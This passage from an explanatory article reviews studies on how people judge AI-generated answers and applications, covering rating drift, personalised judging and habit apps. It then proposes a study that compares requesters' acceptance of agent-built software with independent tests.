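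The trend also appeared among votes from the same internet address over time, so stricter people joining the site can't fully explain it. The votes were on chatbot answers, which people don't have to build their work routines around, so the rate may differ for applications. But the same problem would affect any study that compares how many users accepted an agent's work in 2025 and in 2026. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to keep some unchanged models in every round and measure how much the verdicts on them drift. Correcting for the drift on other models' pairs reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Evaluators of applications could likewise include a few old, unchanged applications in each round.

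Users can also disagree because they want different things. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people, almost all with a technical background, how they try out AI models. 82% said they test them informally on their own tasks. When judging the output, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fitted the way they work.

Itzhak and colleagues then simulated several kinds of user. They had two models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, rewrite short programming tasks to suit each user, and AI judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original tasks and 77% on the personalised ones. For an advanced programmer, its share fell from 91% to 58%. Rewriting the tasks without personalising them changed little. No people took part, so the results show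 how much a verdict can depend on the assumed user but don't measure how much real users differ.

Even people who judge an application made for them may be rating something other than how well it works. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), 300 people chose a goal, such as walking more or spending less time on their phones. Most then received an application that a model generated for that goal, and the rest got a fixed one. Participants felt more strongly that the application was their own when the model had received their interests as well as their goal. The chance to request changes had no detectable effect on ratings, and people who requested more changes gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were dissatisfied to begin with.

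All the ratings came at the end of a single session, so a participant could say whether she liked her walking application, but not whether it counted her steps correctly two weeks later.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares the verdicts of people who needed an application with independent tests of the same application. The public votes come mostly from people with no stake in the result. AISD had both tests and human judgment, but the researchers supplied the judgment. Ahmed and colleagues asked people about applications for their own goals but didn't report testing the software. TiCoder's participants had to recognise a correct function for a goal someone had explained to them. METR's maintainers judged code for their own projects, but they hadn't asked for that code.

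A direct comparison would start with perhaps 100 people who need a small application for their work. An independent team would interview each of them and write requirements and acceptance tests before any code exists. A coding agent would then build each application from the person's own request. The team would run the tests but keep the results secret. Each person would use the application for real work, with a backup in case it failed. They would accept or reject it on the first day, after two weeks and after two months, and give their reasons each time.

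Neither side would count as the ground truth. The researchers would reproduce every reported fault and investigate each combination of verdicts:

| | The requester accepts | The requester rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **All tests pass** | Both may have missed a fault, so experts inspect a sample | The requirements may have omitted something, the application may be awkward to use, or she may have changed her mind |
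| **Some tests fail** | The test may demand something she doesn't need, or she may not have met the fault yet | The two may have found the same fault or entirely different ones |

The first-day verdict would show how well a short trial predicts longer use. The researchers could also measure how observant the requesters are by planting a few harmless faults in a practice copy and counting how many each person notices. They would need more than one verdict for applications with several kinds of user, because the clinic's manager might be happy with a page that her receptionist finds unusable.

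The overlap between the faults found by requesters and those found by tests could give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If requesters find 30 faults, tests find 40 and 12 appear on both lists, then the tests caught 12 of the requesters' 30, or 40%. If they also catch 40% of all faults, there are about 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total. Requesters and tests found 58 between them, so both missed about 42. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

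The estimate assumes that tests are no more or less likely to catch a fault that users notice than any other fault. That is doubtful for software. If users mostly notice awkward screens and tests mostly catch faults triggered by rare inputs, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. If both mainly find the obvious faults, the estimate will be too low. Calculating it separately for different kinds of fault would make it more accurate, but 100 small applications might not contain enough faults of each kind.
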